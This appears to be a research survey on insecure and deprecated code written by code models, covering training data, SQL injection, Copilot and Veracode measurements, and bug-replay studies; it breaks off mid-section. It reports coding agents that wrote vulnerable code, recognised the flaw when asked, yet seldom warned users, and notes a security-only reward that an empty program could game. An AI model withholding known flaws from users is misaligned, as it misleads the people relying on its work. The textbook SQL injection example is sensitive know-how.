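# Insecure and deprecated code that code models copy from public repositories, and whether reviewing models catch it

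## How code models learn from public code, and what counts as a flaw

A code model is a language model that writes, completes or edits computer programs. Programmers use these models through their editors or, increasingly, through coding agents, which let a model open files, run commands and change a whole project. The models learn programming mainly from published code, some of which is insecure or out of date, and a model that writes code (a writing model) may reproduce those flaws. Developers can also have a model review code before they accept it. This reviewing model has usually learned from much the same material, and it may flag the flaws or approve them.

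### Training on public code

Code models are trained on very large collections of text. According to the survey *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025), the usual public sources for code are GitHub repositories and question-and-answer sites such as Stack Overflow. One widely used open collection, The Stack v2, contains roughly 900 billion tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes) in over 600 programming languages. The people who assemble such collections remove duplicates and check licences, but neither step removes an insecure idiom that many unrelated projects each wrote independently. *Bridging Generation and Training* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a review of 114 papers, notes that code and documentation gathered at this scale contain insecure practices and outdated calls as well as programming knowledge.

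The model then learns to predict each token in a file from the tokens before it. It assigns a probability to every possible next token, and training makes the token that actually came next more probable by lowering the loss −log P(xₜ₊₁ | x₁, …, xₜ), averaged over the whole collection. Many code models are also trained to fill a gap between the beginning and the end of a file, which suits completion in an editor, and the target is again whatever the original programmer wrote.

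Suppose 100 files contain the same code up to some point, after which 70 continue with an insecure line and 30 with a safe one. If the model gives the insecure line probability p, its average loss is −0.7 log p − 0.3 log(1 − p), which is lowest at p = 0.7. The model with the lowest loss therefore reproduces the proportions in its training data, whether or not the lines are safe. A tool that always picks the most likely continuation would write the insecure line every time at this point, though only 70% of the files do.

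The probabilities depend on everything that precedes the gap, so code elsewhere in the project also affects what the model writes. Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, gave agents identical tasks in real C and C++ projects and varied only whether similar code elsewhere in the project was secure. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol wrote code that compiled and withstood a known attack in 91% of attempts when the similar code was secure, but in only 42% when it was insecure. All five agents tested showed the effect, so recent models still tend to imitate the code around them despite their later training.

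That later training comes in two main forms. Instruction tuning trains the model on pairs of a request and a good answer, and the model picks up whatever level of security those answers have. In reinforcement learning, the model writes many programs, a scoring rule grades them, and training makes the model more likely to write programs like the high-scoring ones. For code, the natural score is the share of tests that a program passes, so two programs that pass the same tests earn the same reward even if one is less secure. *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (2025) reports that more than 70% of the correctly working code that agents wrote on its benchmark contained exploitable vulnerabilities.

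Adding security to the score is possible but awkward. *SecureCodeRL* (2026) sets the reward at 0.6 times the test score plus 0.4 times a security score from Bandit, an automatic checker for Python. In its pilot evaluation, Bandit found nothing wrong with any program, so the security score was the same for all of them and could not have helped train a model. A model rewarded only for security could score well by writing an empty program, which has no vulnerabilities. *Secure Code Generation via Online Reinforcement Learning with Vulnerability Reward Model* (2026) therefore penalises output that is much shorter than the model's original answer. *SecureVibe* (2026) nevertheless reports more programs that are both working and secure on four benchmarks, after training that combined worked examples of security planning and testing with rewards for secure results.

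### A login query

Many programs keep their users in a database and query it in a language called SQL. A simple Python login might build its query by joining pieces of text:

```python
query = "SELECT * FROM users WHERE name = '" + name + "' AND password = '" + password + "'"
db.execute(query)
```

If Alice types her name and the password `tulip`, the database receives:

```sql
SELECT * FROM users WHERE name = 'alice' AND password = 'tulip'
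```

It returns a row only if both match. Now an attacker types `alice' --` as the name and any password at all:

```sql
SELECT * FROM users WHERE name = 'alice' --' AND password = 'x'
```

The attacker's quotation mark closes the name early, and in SQL two hyphens start a comment. The database ignores the password check and returns Alice's row, and the program logs the attacker in as Alice. This is SQL injection. The standard remedy is a parameterised query:

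```python
db.execute("SELECT * FROM users WHERE name = ? AND password = ?", (name, password))
```

Here the program hands over the query and the values separately. The database has already settled the structure of the query when it fills in the values, so it looks for a user whose name is literally `alice' --` and finds nobody. (A real site would also store a slow, salted hash of each password and never the password itself.)

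An ordinary test suite would try a correct password and a wrong one, and both versions of the code would pass. Only a test with a quotation mark in the input would distinguish them, so a reward based on the ordinary tests would be the same for both.

*From Vulnerabilities to Remediation* (Basic and Giaretta, 2024), a review whose current version runs to January 2026, found that 17 of 21 studies reported injection flaws in model-written code, and nine of those listed SQL injection specifically. Newer models mostly avoid SQL injection. *SoK* (Patir, Guo and colleagues, 2026) found that correct defences dominate where a weakness has one well-defined remedy, and gives SQL injection as its leading example.

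### Habit, knowledge and application

The login query illustrates three things a model may have learned: the *habit* of joining user input into SQL text when asked for a database lookup, the *knowledge* from security guides and forum warnings that doing so is dangerous, and *application*, the tendency to use that knowledge when nobody has mentioned security. Next-token training does not force these to agree, because the model learns to continue a discussion of injection from forum warnings and to continue a login function from other login functions.

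Patir and colleagues tested whether models know secure-coding rules and whether they write secure code. They asked four models 6,382 questions about the rules, and the models' average scores on each set of rules were between 86% and 97%. They then had models write code and attacked that code. Qwen2.5-14B, a small open model, produced working and secure code for 41% of 119 short tasks, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini did so for 61%. The figures fell to 4% and 34% on 392 web applications.

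The gap is real, but the raw comparison exaggerates it. Choosing among fixed answers is easier than writing a program, and many of the web applications failed because they did not run. Of GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini's working applications, 65% were secure. The short tasks provide better evidence of unused knowledge. When Patir and colleagues added a general reminder about security to these tasks, GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini went from failing the security test to passing it on 20 tasks, and from passing to failing on 6. The reminder did not explain any particular weakness, so the model must already have had most of the knowledge it needed.

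A model's knowledge of secure coding can also be partial. In one task, a model had to stop an attacker from inserting line breaks into a web response. It validated the input, as the rule requires, but only checked that the text was valid Unicode. Line breaks are valid Unicode, so the attack succeeded.

Newer agents show more clearly that a model can know about a flaw and still write it. Sun and colleagues asked three agents whether the vulnerable C and C++ code each had written contained bugs. On average, the agents named the specific flaw in 69.9% of cases. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did so in 75.8% of cases, but it had not warned the user about the flaw in any of its closing messages. Across five agents, the share of vulnerable programs that came with an unprompted warning ranged from 0% to 11.8%.

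### Kinds of flaw

A *weakness* is a type of coding mistake with security consequences. The Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a public catalogue, gives each type a number, such as CWE-89 for SQL injection. A *known vulnerability* is a specific flaw in a specific product, recorded in a separate public list called Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE). For example, CVE-2021-44228 is a flaw in certain versions of the logging library Log4j. A program can contain a weakness that nobody has catalogued. It can also inherit a known vulnerability from an old version of a library, even if the program's own code has no flaws.

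A *deprecated API* is a library function that its maintainers advise against using and usually plan to remove. One example, from He and colleagues, is `DataFrame.append()` in the Python data library pandas, which fails on pandas 2.0 and later. Deprecation need not involve security, and often the code simply stops working.

These categories age differently, which matters because every model has a *knowledge cutoff*, the date after which its training data contains little or nothing. Joining user input into SQL was known to be unsafe long before any current model existed, so the warnings had ample time to enter the training data. But a model cannot have learned in training about a function deprecated or a vulnerability discovered after its cutoff. It can get that information only by looking it up or being given it. Even a model with a later cutoff may still use a deprecated function, because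 its training data would contain a short deprecation notice alongside years of published code that calls the function.

### Ways of establishing a flaw

Any count of flaws depends on how the researchers decided what was flawed. The method that takes the least work is *static analysis*, which automatically inspects code for suspicious patterns or data flows without running it. Bandit and Semgrep work largely by matching patterns, while CodeQL can also follow data from one function to another. These tools can wrongly count code that matches a suspicious pattern but is harmless in its setting, and they can miss flaws that have no recognisable pattern, such as a missing check on who may see a record.

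*Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation* (Lunghi, Djire and colleagues, 2026) reports that static analysis tools both missed flaws and raised false alarms. On one benchmark, Bandit and Semgrep flagged at most 5.6% of the programs that worked but were insecure. On another, Semgrep flagged a network setting that the task explicitly required, and the models removed the setting in 79 of 83 cases. A tool's alerts are also a poor measure of security when the models have already used them to write the code. On a third benchmark, feeding alerts back to the models significantly raised the share of working programs without alerts in all 12 comparisons, but a separate model judge, which the researchers had validated against human labels, confirmed a significant gain in security in only two.

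*Security tests* run a program on a prepared list of hostile inputs, such as the name with the quotation mark above. A failure is strong evidence of a flaw, but a program that passes may still be vulnerable to other inputs, so the share of programs that pass is an upper bound on the share that are secure. Broken programs can also pass, because an application that doesn't start can't leak anything. Careful researchers therefore count a program as a success only if it works and withstands the attacks.

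A *solver* can sometimes prove that a failing input exists. In *Broken by Default*, Blain and Noiseux (2026), whose company makes the analysis tool they evaluate, apply this method to C code that reserves memory for n four-byte integers. They ask the solver Z3 for a value of n at which 4n overflows 32-bit arithmetic. One such value is n = 2³⁰ + 1. Then 4n is 2³² + 4, which wraps round to 4, so the program reserves room for one integer and then writes more than a billion. The proof applies to the formula given to Z3, but not necessarily to the program. If the surrounding code never allows n above 100, the input cannot arise, and where memory sizes have 64 bits, this value does not overflow. The method also misses any kind of flaw that nobody has translated into a formula.

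The most convincing evidence of a flaw is a *working exploit*, an attack that someone has carried out on the running program. Pourleyli, Urmi and Melo (2026), in *Beyond Static Guarantees*, started with 654 Python samples in which Bandit and Semgrep had found nothing. A language model flagged possible weaknesses in 235 of them and then wrote attacks to run in a sandbox. The attacks succeeded fully or partly in 95 samples, or 14.5% of the 654. Many of the samples came from collections of deliberately risky code, so the rate is a poor guide to everyday software. Counting exploits tends to miss flaws, because an attack may fail only because the attacker is weak, and here the model never attacked the files in which it had flagged nothing. It can also overcount flaws if the test harness gives the attacker access that a real deployment would not.

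Some studies use a language model as the judge. This scales well, but *Secure Agentic Coding through Counterexample-Grounded Feedback* (2026) warns that the model's verdicts vary widely with the prompt and the context. Using a model as the judge is also close to circular when a study measures how well models review code.

### Scoring a reviewer

Once the flaws are established, two numbers describe a reviewer. The *miss rate* is the share of flawed code that it fails to flag, and the *false alarm rate* is the share of sound code that it wrongly flags. Take 100 functions, of which 20 are flawed and 80 are sound:

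| Reviewer | Flaws missed | Miss rate | Sound functions flagged | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flags everything | 0 of 20 | 0% | 80 of 80 | 100% |
| Flags nothing | 20 of 20 | 100% | 0 of 80 | 0% |
| Tosses a coin | about 10 of 20 | 50% | about 40 of 80 | 50% |
| Does useful work | 5 of 20 | 25% | 8 of 80 | 10% |

The reviewer that flags every function has a miss rate of zero, but it is useless because its verdict is always the same. How far a developer can trust the useful reviewer's flags depends on how common flaws are. In the table, it raises 23 flags, and 15 are right. If only 20 functions in 1,000 were flawed, the same miss and false-alarm rates would give about 113 flags, still with 15 right, and a busy developer might well stop reading them.

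A static analyzer can pass about the right number of programs while missing many flaws and raising many false alarms. In *Persistent Human Feedback, LLMs, and Static Analyzers for Secure Code Generation* (Firouzi and Ghafari, 2026), people checked 1,080 programs by GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, each for one particular weakness. They judged 61% secure, and the analyzer Semgrep passed 60%. These totals nearly matched because Semgrep's errors roughly cancelled out. It missed 46% of the flawed programs, and its published precision implies that it wrongly flagged about a third of the secure ones. CodeQL, another analyzer, wrongly flagged only about 11% of the secure programs but missed 66% of the flawed ones.

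The 69.9% detection rate that Sun and colleagues report means a miss rate of about 30%. They report no false alarm rate because they asked the agent only about code they already knew was vulnerable. They required the agent to name the specific flaw, but an agent that lists a dozen possible bugs in every file could still score well.

These measures need to show whether a reviewing model that tends to write the same flawed code as the writing model has still learned to recognize the flaws. If it has, asking for a review should be enough to make it identify them, and its miss rate should be low even for code it would have written itself. Otherwise, asking will not help, and a different model that learned from the same repositories may miss the same flaws.

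## How often code assistants write known weaknesses: the Copilot experiment and its successors

GitHub released a preview of its coding assistant Copilot in June 2021. Copilot read the file a programmer was working on and suggested the next lines. Its model, from OpenAI's Codex family, was trained on public GitHub code, which GitHub acknowledged at the launch included insecure patterns. That August, *Asleep at the Keyboard?* (Pearce, Ahmad and colleagues, 2021) reported the first systematic measurement of how often Copilot's suggestions were insecure. Researchers still compare later results with its figure of about 40%.

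### The 2021 experiment

The researchers started from a 2021 list of the 25 most dangerous software weaknesses, published by MITRE, which maintains the CWE catalogue. They dropped seven, mostly because a single file of code isn't enough to judge them. They wrote three scenarios for each of the other 18. Each scenario was a short, unfinished program in Python or C, with a comment describing what should come next. The program had no flaw at first, but a naive completion could introduce one. One scenario asked for a web page that takes an address from the visitor and runs the system's `ping` command on it.

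The researchers requested 25 suggestions for each scenario. They repaired trivial errors such as a missing brace, discarded duplicates and anything that still would not compile, and inserted each remaining suggestion into the program. CodeQL then searched the program for the one weakness the scenario targeted. Where CodeQL could not determine whether the weakness was present, as with upload forms that accept dangerous files, the researchers read the code themselves. They did not check whether the code did what the comment asked.

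They added two smaller sets: 17 variants of a single database prompt, and 18 scenarios in Verilog, a language for designing computer chips.

| Set | Scenarios | Programs | Programs with the target weakness | Scenarios where the top suggestion had it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 weaknesses, Python and C | 54 | 1,084 | 477 (44%) | 24 |
| Variants of one SQL prompt | 17 | 407 | 152 (37%) | 4 |
| Chip design in Verilog | 18 | 198 | 56 (28%) | 7 |
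| Total | 89 | 1,689 | 685 (41%) | 35 (39%) |

Some accounts of the study give a total of 1,692 programs, but the three sets add up to 1,689. The paper's discussion gives the overall share as 40.73%, slightly more than the 40.6% calculated from the three sets.

The rates varied widely between weaknesses. In the C scenarios about reserving memory, 58 of 66 programs used the memory without checking that the system had provided it. When the task was to run an operating-system command on text from a user, 55 of 66 programs let the user add commands of their own. 33 of 57 programs were vulnerable to SQL injection. Copilot did much better on cross-site scripting, with only 12 of 63 programs having the flaw. In cross-site scripting, a site puts a visitor's text into a page without neutralising it, so a script hidden in the text runs in other people's browsers.

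Pearce and colleagues also varied the prompt in a database task to see how Copilot's output changed. With the baseline prompt, 6 of 25 programs were injectable. When they placed another database function above the gap, none of 18 programs were injectable if that function was safe, and 17 of 18 were if it was injectable. Sun and colleagues found the same dependence on surrounding code in coding agents five years later. Spelling mistakes in the file gave 13 injectable programs out of 23, and a comment asking for the code "in a secure manner" gave 10 out of 25. The last result is hard to interpret, since 6 and 10 out of 25 could easily come from the same underlying rate.

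### What the 40% figure measures

Pearce and colleagues wrote scenarios in which a known weakness was a likely mistake, so the figure doesn't measure how much of Copilot's everyday output was insecure. Most programming, such as sorting a list of names, offers fewer opportunities for these weaknesses. The researchers also gave each weakness three scenarios, regardless of how often programmers encounter it in practice. And they removed duplicates, so a line that Copilot offered ten times counted only once. The 39% rate for top suggestions avoids the problem with duplicates and is closer to what a programmer who accepted the default would have received.

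Other choices lowered the figure. CodeQL looked for one weakness per program, so a registration page without SQL injection passed even if it stored passwords badly. If Copilot built an injectable query but stopped before sending it to the database, the researchers counted the program as safe. They also gave Copilot the benefit of the doubt when it called a function that did not exist, and useless code could count as secure.

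"Vulnerable" here means that the code shows a catalogued weakness, whether or not anyone could exploit it. In one scenario, the program generates three random numbers and must convert them to text. Copilot's top suggestion set aside 32 characters for each:

```c
float a = (float)rand();
char s1[32];
sprintf(s1, "%f", a);
```

The researchers count this code as writing past the end of the buffer, because `%f` can produce far more than 32 characters. But on the Linux system they used, `rand()` never returns more than 2,147,483,647, which takes 17 characters in this format. The buffer cannot overflow unless someone later changes where the numbers come from. A careful reviewer would object to code this fragile, but an attacker could not exploit it.

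### The 2023 replication

*Assessing the Security of GitHub Copilot's Generated Code* (Majdinasab, Bishop and colleagues, 2023) repeated the Python part of the experiment with newer versions of Copilot and CodeQL, using 29 of the original scenarios, which covered 12 weaknesses. According to the abstract, the share of vulnerable suggestions fell from 36.54% to 27.25%. The introduction gives 35.35% and 25.06% instead, but the scenario-by-scenario results match the abstract's second figure, with 112 of 411 suggestions vulnerable.

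The 2021 figure in this comparison is slightly wrong. For one scenario about hard-coded passwords, Majdinasab and colleagues list 1 vulnerable program out of 22, but the original paper has 11 out of 21. Correcting that row raises the 2021 rate to 38.4% and makes the improvement look larger.

A more serious problem is that the two teams judged some of the code by different rules. In three scenarios about storing passwords, Pearce and colleagues counted weak hash functions such as MD5 as a flaw. Majdinasab and colleagues deliberately ignored the strength of the hash, and the number of flawed programs in those scenarios fell from 40 of 61 to 3 of 46. Majdinasab's team also had to replace the CodeQL queries for hard-coded passwords and for one scenario about unpacking archives, because the old queries no longer ran. The number of flawed programs in those scenarios fell from 30 of 72 to 0 of 53.

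Without these seven scenarios, the pooled rate is 34% in 2021 and 35% in 2023. Pooling gives more weight to scenarios that happened to produce many distinct suggestions. If the 22 remaining scenarios count equally, the rate is 36% in 2021 and 27% in 2023. Copilot probably improved on some tasks, but the replication is poor evidence of how much it improved overall. SQL injection appeared in 33 of 57 programs in 2021 and 23 of 52 in 2023, while unsafe loading of data in formats that can carry executable instructions rose from 20 of 68 to 35 of 57.

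### Code that programmers kept

Both experiments counted suggestions, many of which a programmer might have rejected. Fu, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Security Weaknesses of Copilot-Generated Code in GitHub Projects*, studied published code instead. They searched GitHub for projects whose descriptions or comments credited an AI tool, and collected 733 snippets, mainly from Copilot but also from its competitors CodeWhisperer and Codeium. They checked the snippets for every kind of weakness that CodeQL and other analyzers could detect. The analyzers flagged 29.5% of the Python snippets and 24.2% of the JavaScript ones, and found 43 types of weakness across the two languages.

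These rates are lower than 40% even though the search was broader, which fits with the 2021 scenarios' focus on risky tasks. The lower rates have their own biases. The sample contains only code that its owners chose to label as Copilot's, because nothing else in a source file identifies it, and those owners may have edited the code. The most common weakness was the use of insufficiently random values. This matters a great deal in a password-reset code but not in a game's dice roll, and an analyzer often can't distinguish the two uses. Fu and colleagues filtered the raw alerts but did not attack the programs.

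The researchers also asked Copilot Chat, the conversational version of the tool, to repair the flagged code. It fixed 19.3% of the problems when given only the "fix" command, and up to 55.5% when also given the analyzer's warning.

In *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?*, Perry and colleagues (2022) tested whether people write less secure code with an assistant than without one, which the results above don't show. They gave 47 participants security-related tasks in Python, JavaScript and C, such as encrypting a message or storing a record in a database. Some participants could consult an assistant based on Codex. They wrote less secure code on most of the tasks than those without the assistant, yet were more likely to believe that their code was secure. Among those with the assistant, participants who trusted it less and reworked their prompts more wrote code with fewer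 vulnerabilities.

A user study by Sandoval and colleagues, which Fu and colleagues discuss, reached the milder conclusion that programmers with an assistant produced critical security bugs at most about 10% more often than those without. The two studies set different tasks, and both used assistants that are now obsolete. The finding about confidence may apply to current tools better than the finding about code, since a fluent answer is at least as persuasive today, but neither experiment can confirm this.

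### Veracode's series, 2025 to 2026

The longest-running measurement comes from Veracode, a company that sells code scanners. Its *Spring 2026 GenAI Code Security Update* (2026) describes 80 tasks in which a model completes one function from a comment. The tasks cover four languages (Java, JavaScript, C# and Python) and four weaknesses, with five tasks for each combination of language and weakness. Each function can be written securely or insecurely, and the prompt does not mention security. Veracode's own scanner then checks the result for known flaws.

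Two of the weaknesses, SQL injection and cross-site scripting, also appeared in the Copilot study. The other two are the use of broken or outdated cryptography and log injection, in which an attacker puts line breaks into text that the program logs. The text after a break looks like a separate entry, so the attacker can forge events or hide real ones.

In 2025 about 55% of the generated functions passed, and the average barely moved until the autumn of 2026:

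| | Spring 2026 | July 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average pass rate | 55% | 56% | 62% |
| Cryptography | 86% | 87% | 87.4% |
| SQL injection | 82% | 83% | 83.7% |
| Cross-site scripting | 15% | 15% | 18% |
| Log injection | 13% | 12% | 12.6% |

Java has had the lowest pass rate throughout. In spring it was 29%, compared with 57% to 62% for the other three languages, and by October it had risen to only 31%. Veracode reports that the share of output with correct syntax rose from about 50% in 2023 to over 95%, while the security pass rate stayed between 45% and 55%.

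Individual models differ more than the averages suggest. In Veracode's October 2025 round (Veracode, 2025), OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini scored 72% and GPT-5 scored 70%, while Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 50%. Both OpenAI models reason at length before answering, and Veracode suggests that this reasoning acts as a kind of internal review. Veracode's *2026 GenAI Code Security Report* (2026) reports that in summer 2026 GPT-5.5 led the 11 new models with 68%, and six of them scored between 50% and 53%. eSecurity Planet's *Veracode Finds AI-Generated Code Still Struggles With Security* lists GPT-5.3-Codex and Claude Opus 4.8 as the runners-up, both at 62%.

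In October 2026, Veracode (2026) reported what it called the first meaningful gain since 2025, with Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6-Sol tied for first place at 73%. It described this as a record, up from 68%, but it had reported 72% for GPT-5 Mini a year earlier. The one-point difference is less than one of the 80 tasks, so OpenAI's best score was about the same in October 2026 as in October 2025. Anthropic's scores rose from 50% to 62% to 73%, although part of that rise may reflect the switch from Sonnet to the larger Opus models. The results look more like Anthropic catching up with OpenAI than an advance in the best score.

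There are also reasons to doubt the rise in the average. Vonk (2026), in *AI-written code is getting safer, mostly where it was easy*, points out that the set of models had grown from 11 to 18 by October, so stronger newcomers could raise the average without any existing model improving. He also found that the October figures are inconsistent. The 18 models' scores average 62%, but the pass rates average only 50.4% across the four weaknesses and 52.9% across the four languages. All three averages should be the same if every group has the same number of tasks. The spring figures are inconsistent too, with averages of 49% for the weaknesses and 51.5% for the languages, against a headline of 55%. Perhaps the breakdowns include older models that the headline leaves out, but Vonk found no explanation in the October announcement.

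This matters for the most quoted finding of the series, that models have hardly begun to avoid cross-site scripting and log injection. If the October round used the same 80 tasks, a model that scored 73% passed about 58 of them. Even if it passed all 40 tasks on SQL injection and cryptography, it must also have passed at least 18 of the 40 on cross-site scripting and log injection. That is 45%, far above the averages of 18% and 12.6% in the table. The best models would therefore do considerably better on at least one of these two weaknesses than the published breakdown suggests.

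Veracode attributes the low scores to the difficulty of following user input through many functions and files. These tasks are a weak test of that limitation because each requires only a single function, though the limitation may well be real. The model may also write the function as if another part of the program will clean the text, as web frameworks often do. A human programmer might make the same assumption, and in a real project it would sometimes be correct.

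### Tests that attack the code

*Smarter, but Not Safer*, by Cannavale, Recupito and colleagues, tested three families of models over four generations each: GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-5.2, Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude 4.5 Sonnet, and Meta's Llama 3 to Llama 4 Scout. Every model wrote ten solutions to each of 119 tasks, which covered 31 weaknesses. The researchers ran ordinary tests to see whether each solution worked, then attacked it in a sandbox instead of using a scanner. In all three families, models produced working code for more than 90% of the tasks. The share of tasks with code that was both working and secure grew more slowly. The gap between the two shares narrowed slightly for the GPT and Claude models, and not significantly for Llama.

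The 90% is generous, because a task counts as solved if any one of the ten solutions passes. The study also switched off GPT-5.2's reasoning, the feature that seems to help most in Veracode's tests, to keep the model comparable with older ones. The results for each weakness are more informative. Nearly every attempt failed the log injection tests, across all model families and generations, which shows that Veracode's low scores for log injection are not just an artefact of its scanner. GPT and Claude models gradually got better at confining file access to the permitted folder, while Llama models did not. Some of the newest models made memory errors in C and C++ that their predecessors had avoided by writing more cautious code.

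A July 2026 study by Kabanov found a wider gap. Between 83% and 95% of the answers worked, but only 24% to 36% both worked and were secure. If 90% of a model's answers work and 30% both work and are secure, two-thirds of its working code is insecure.

Coding agents that build whole applications have produced a different pattern. In 2026 the trade publication CSO Online reported on a test by Tenzai, a security start-up, in which five agents each built the same three applications. Tenzai found no exploitable SQL injection or cross-site scripting in the 15 programs, but it found many authorisation flaws, where a program identifies a user but fails to check what that user may do. For instance, an online shop might let any logged-in customer open another customer's order by changing the number in the web address.

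### Why the results disagree

A benchmark's average pass rate depends heavily on which weaknesses it tests. In Vonk's October table, the models pass about 86% of tasks on SQL injection and cryptography combined, but about 15% of those on cross-site scripting and log injection. A benchmark that tested only the first pair would make the problem look nearly solved. Veracode's four categories do not include the authorisation flaws that dominated Tenzai's results, and Pearce and colleagues left missing authorisation out of their 18 weaknesses because they regarded it as an architectural fault.

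Scoring rules affect the reported rates as much. Cross-site scripting affected 19% of Copilot's programs in 2021 but 82% of the functions in Veracode's latest round, and models are unlikely to have become four times worse at avoiding it. In one of the 2021 scenarios, Copilot passed the visitor's name to a page template, and the researchers counted this as safe because the template might neutralise the text. A stricter rule would have given a higher rate. *Position* (Tessa, Olatunji and colleagues, 2026) argues more generally that evaluations of secure code generation use such different datasets and analyzers that nobody can fairly compare the gains they report.

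The difference between a single function and a whole application probably explains much of the contrast between Veracode and Tenzai. An agent building a website usually works within a framework that escapes text by default and includes a database library that encourages parameterised queries. A model completing one isolated function may have neither. But an application has to determine which customer may see which order on almost every page, and an isolated function seldom does. The C and C++ results of Sun and colleagues show that agents still produce the older flaws in some settings. Tenzai's sample of fifteen programs is also small, and an attacker with more time might have found an injection flaw that its testers missed.

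Comparisons over time are most reliable within a single series of tests and for a single weakness. SQL injection shows the clearest progress, though the tests differ too much to give a rate of improvement. It affected 58% of the relevant Copilot programs in 2021, 44% in the 2023 replication and about 16% of Veracode's tasks in October 2026. There is no comparable sign of progress on log injection.

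Some of these numbers come from companies with a stake in them. Veracode sells scanners, and Tenzai sells automated penetration testing (attacking a customer's software to find its flaws). Blain and Noiseux's solver study of 3,500 model-written programs also used their own company's tool. Public research agencies helped to fund the 2021 Copilot study, and university researchers compared the model generations. Independent work has also found many flaws, so the commercial results are not just marketing, but the companies' advice deserves more suspicion than their measurements. Vonk notes that Veracode's October post recommends a mid-priced model combined with its scanner over a top model with no checks. Lunghi and colleagues found that a scanner used to guide repairs is a poor tool for evaluating the repaired code.

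## Whether the flaws come from the training data

A common explanation for insecure code suggestions is that the model copied them from GitHub. If so, the training data must contain such flaws, and the model must write fewer of them when trained on data without them. Anyone can search an open training collection for flaws, but testing their effect on the model is much harder because it requires training the same model twice, once with the flawed code and once without it.

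He and colleagues reviewed 114 papers and found only ten that connected vulnerable training examples with insecure output. Some of the ten searched training collections, some examined model output, and others changed the training data. According to the review, few studies vary one property of the data while keeping the model and its settings fixed. Many companies also keep their training data secret, so outsiders cannot trace a line of output to its source.

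### Flawed files in an open collection

Jahanshahi and Mockus (2025), in *Cracks in The Stack*, measured how much of The Stack v2 was already out of date. Git, which most public projects use to record changes, gives every version of a file a fingerprint computed from its contents. They looked up the fingerprints of the dataset's files in World of Code, an archive of nearly all public repositories and their histories. If any project had later replaced a version, the archive contained the replacement and the programmer's note about the change. They counted the change as a bug fix if the note contained a word such as "fix" or "bug", and as a security fix if it cited a CVE number. The method can find a fix even if the programmer made it in a different project's copy of the file.

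The full collection contains 583 million file versions. In a random sample, 17.3% had a newer version somewhere, and about a sixth of those had received a bug fix. In a smaller edition of 87 million versions, which the collection's makers had filtered and stripped of near-duplicates, 10.2% were outdated, and about a seventh of those had received a bug fix. The newer versions had a median date of June 2020, years before the collection came out in 2024.

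Across the smaller edition, 19,944 file versions, or about one in 4,400, were followed by a version whose commit message cited a CVE. The messages cited 6,947 different CVEs. The true number of vulnerable files could be much higher, because many programmers fix a vulnerability without citing its CVE number and most weaknesses never get one. But the count may also include harmless files, because a security fix can change those too. In the sample from the full collection, just 845 such changes replaced 20,765 file versions.

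Insecure coding patterns are far more common than catalogued vulnerabilities. Improta, Tufano and colleagues (2025), in *Quality In, Quality Out*, ran Semgrep over 4.4 million Python functions from the original version of The Stack. Semgrep flagged 5% of them for some quality problem, including roughly 1% of all the functions for a security problem. The most common security alert was for loading data in formats that can carry executable instructions.

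Even if only 1% of the training code is flawed, it could still help explain the failure rates in the previous section, because the share can be much higher for a particular task. For example, if 2% of functions query a database and half of those are open to injection, injectable code makes up only 1% of the collection. An audit of the code cannot show how those examples affect a model's output. Jahanshahi and Mockus acknowledge that they assumed flawed files have an effect and did not test it.

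### Replaying old mistakes

Asare, Nagappan and Asokan (2022), in *Is GitHub's Copilot as Bad as Humans at Introducing Vulnerabilities in Code?*, tested Copilot at points where programmers had introduced vulnerabilities. They took 153 vulnerabilities from Big-Vul, a public dataset that links CVEs in C and C++ projects to the changes that fixed them. For each one, they deleted the vulnerable lines and everything after them, then accepted Copilot's first suggestion of code.

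Copilot repeated the vulnerability in 51 cases (33%), wrote the later fix in 39 (25%), and wrote something else in 63 (41%). The researchers did not check whether those 63 suggestions were secure. The gap between 51 and 39 is only weak evidence that Copilot is more likely to repeat a vulnerability than to write the fix, since 90 coin tosses would split at least this unevenly about one time in four.

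Asare and colleagues tested Copilot only on scenarios in which a human developer had introduced a vulnerability, so the human failure rate was 100% by design. This weakens their conclusion that Copilot is not as bad as human developers at introducing vulnerabilities, because another programmer given the same files might also have avoided many of them.

The results suggest some memorisation. 35 suggestions were identical to the vulnerable code and 31 were identical to the fix. GitHub had reported that Copilot copied passages of more than 150 characters only about 1% of the time, and most of the suggestions in this study were longer than that. Both versions of each file were public before Copilot's release, so its model may have learned from either or both. Copilot also wrote the fix more often for recent vulnerabilities, in 16% of those published in 2017 and 41% of those from 2019, but it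 repeated the flaw about a third of the time for vulnerabilities from each year.

A model can also repeat a vulnerability without having seen the project, since some of the vulnerabilities were simply missing input checks. In these cases, whenever Copilot's suggestion matched either the vulnerable or the fixed version, it matched the vulnerable one.

In *Large Language Models and Simple, Stupid Bugs*, Jesse, Ahmed and colleagues (2023) ran a much larger replay with ordinary one-line bugs from Java projects, such as a call to the wrong method or the use of the wrong variable. They discarded duplicates and any bug whose fix had also changed other code, since the surrounding code could then give away the bug or the fix, which left 16,899 bugs. They gave the code preceding each bug to Codex and two families of open models, CodeGen and PolyCoder, and searched each completion for the known bug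 or the known fix.

Most completions contained neither the known bug nor its fix. Among the rest, the bug appeared up to twice as often as the fix. Codex assigned bugs and fixes about equally high probabilities, so those probabilities did not help distinguish them.

Both replays have the same weakness as evidence of copying. They use places where a person wrote a particular wrong line, so the line was plausible there. A model that has learned how people usually write code may also assign it a high probability, even if it has never seen that file. Replaying mistakes from projects published after the model's knowledge cutoff would distinguish copying from this general learning, because the model could not have memorised those mistakes.

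Jesse and colleagues also lowered the ratio of known bugs to fixes in most models' output, without changing the models, by inserting automatically generated comments before the gap. For Codex, this worked even when the comments were generated from the buggy code.

### ChatGPT and Stack Overflow

If a model mostly repeats its sources, its answer to a forum question should have the same flaws as the forum's answer. Hamer, d'Amorim and Williams (*Just another copy and paste?*, 2024) tested this with security-related Java questions from Stack Overflow. They sent the text of each question to ChatGPT, which ran on GPT-3.5 at the time, and used CodeQL to compare 108 of its snippets with 108 from the forum's answers.

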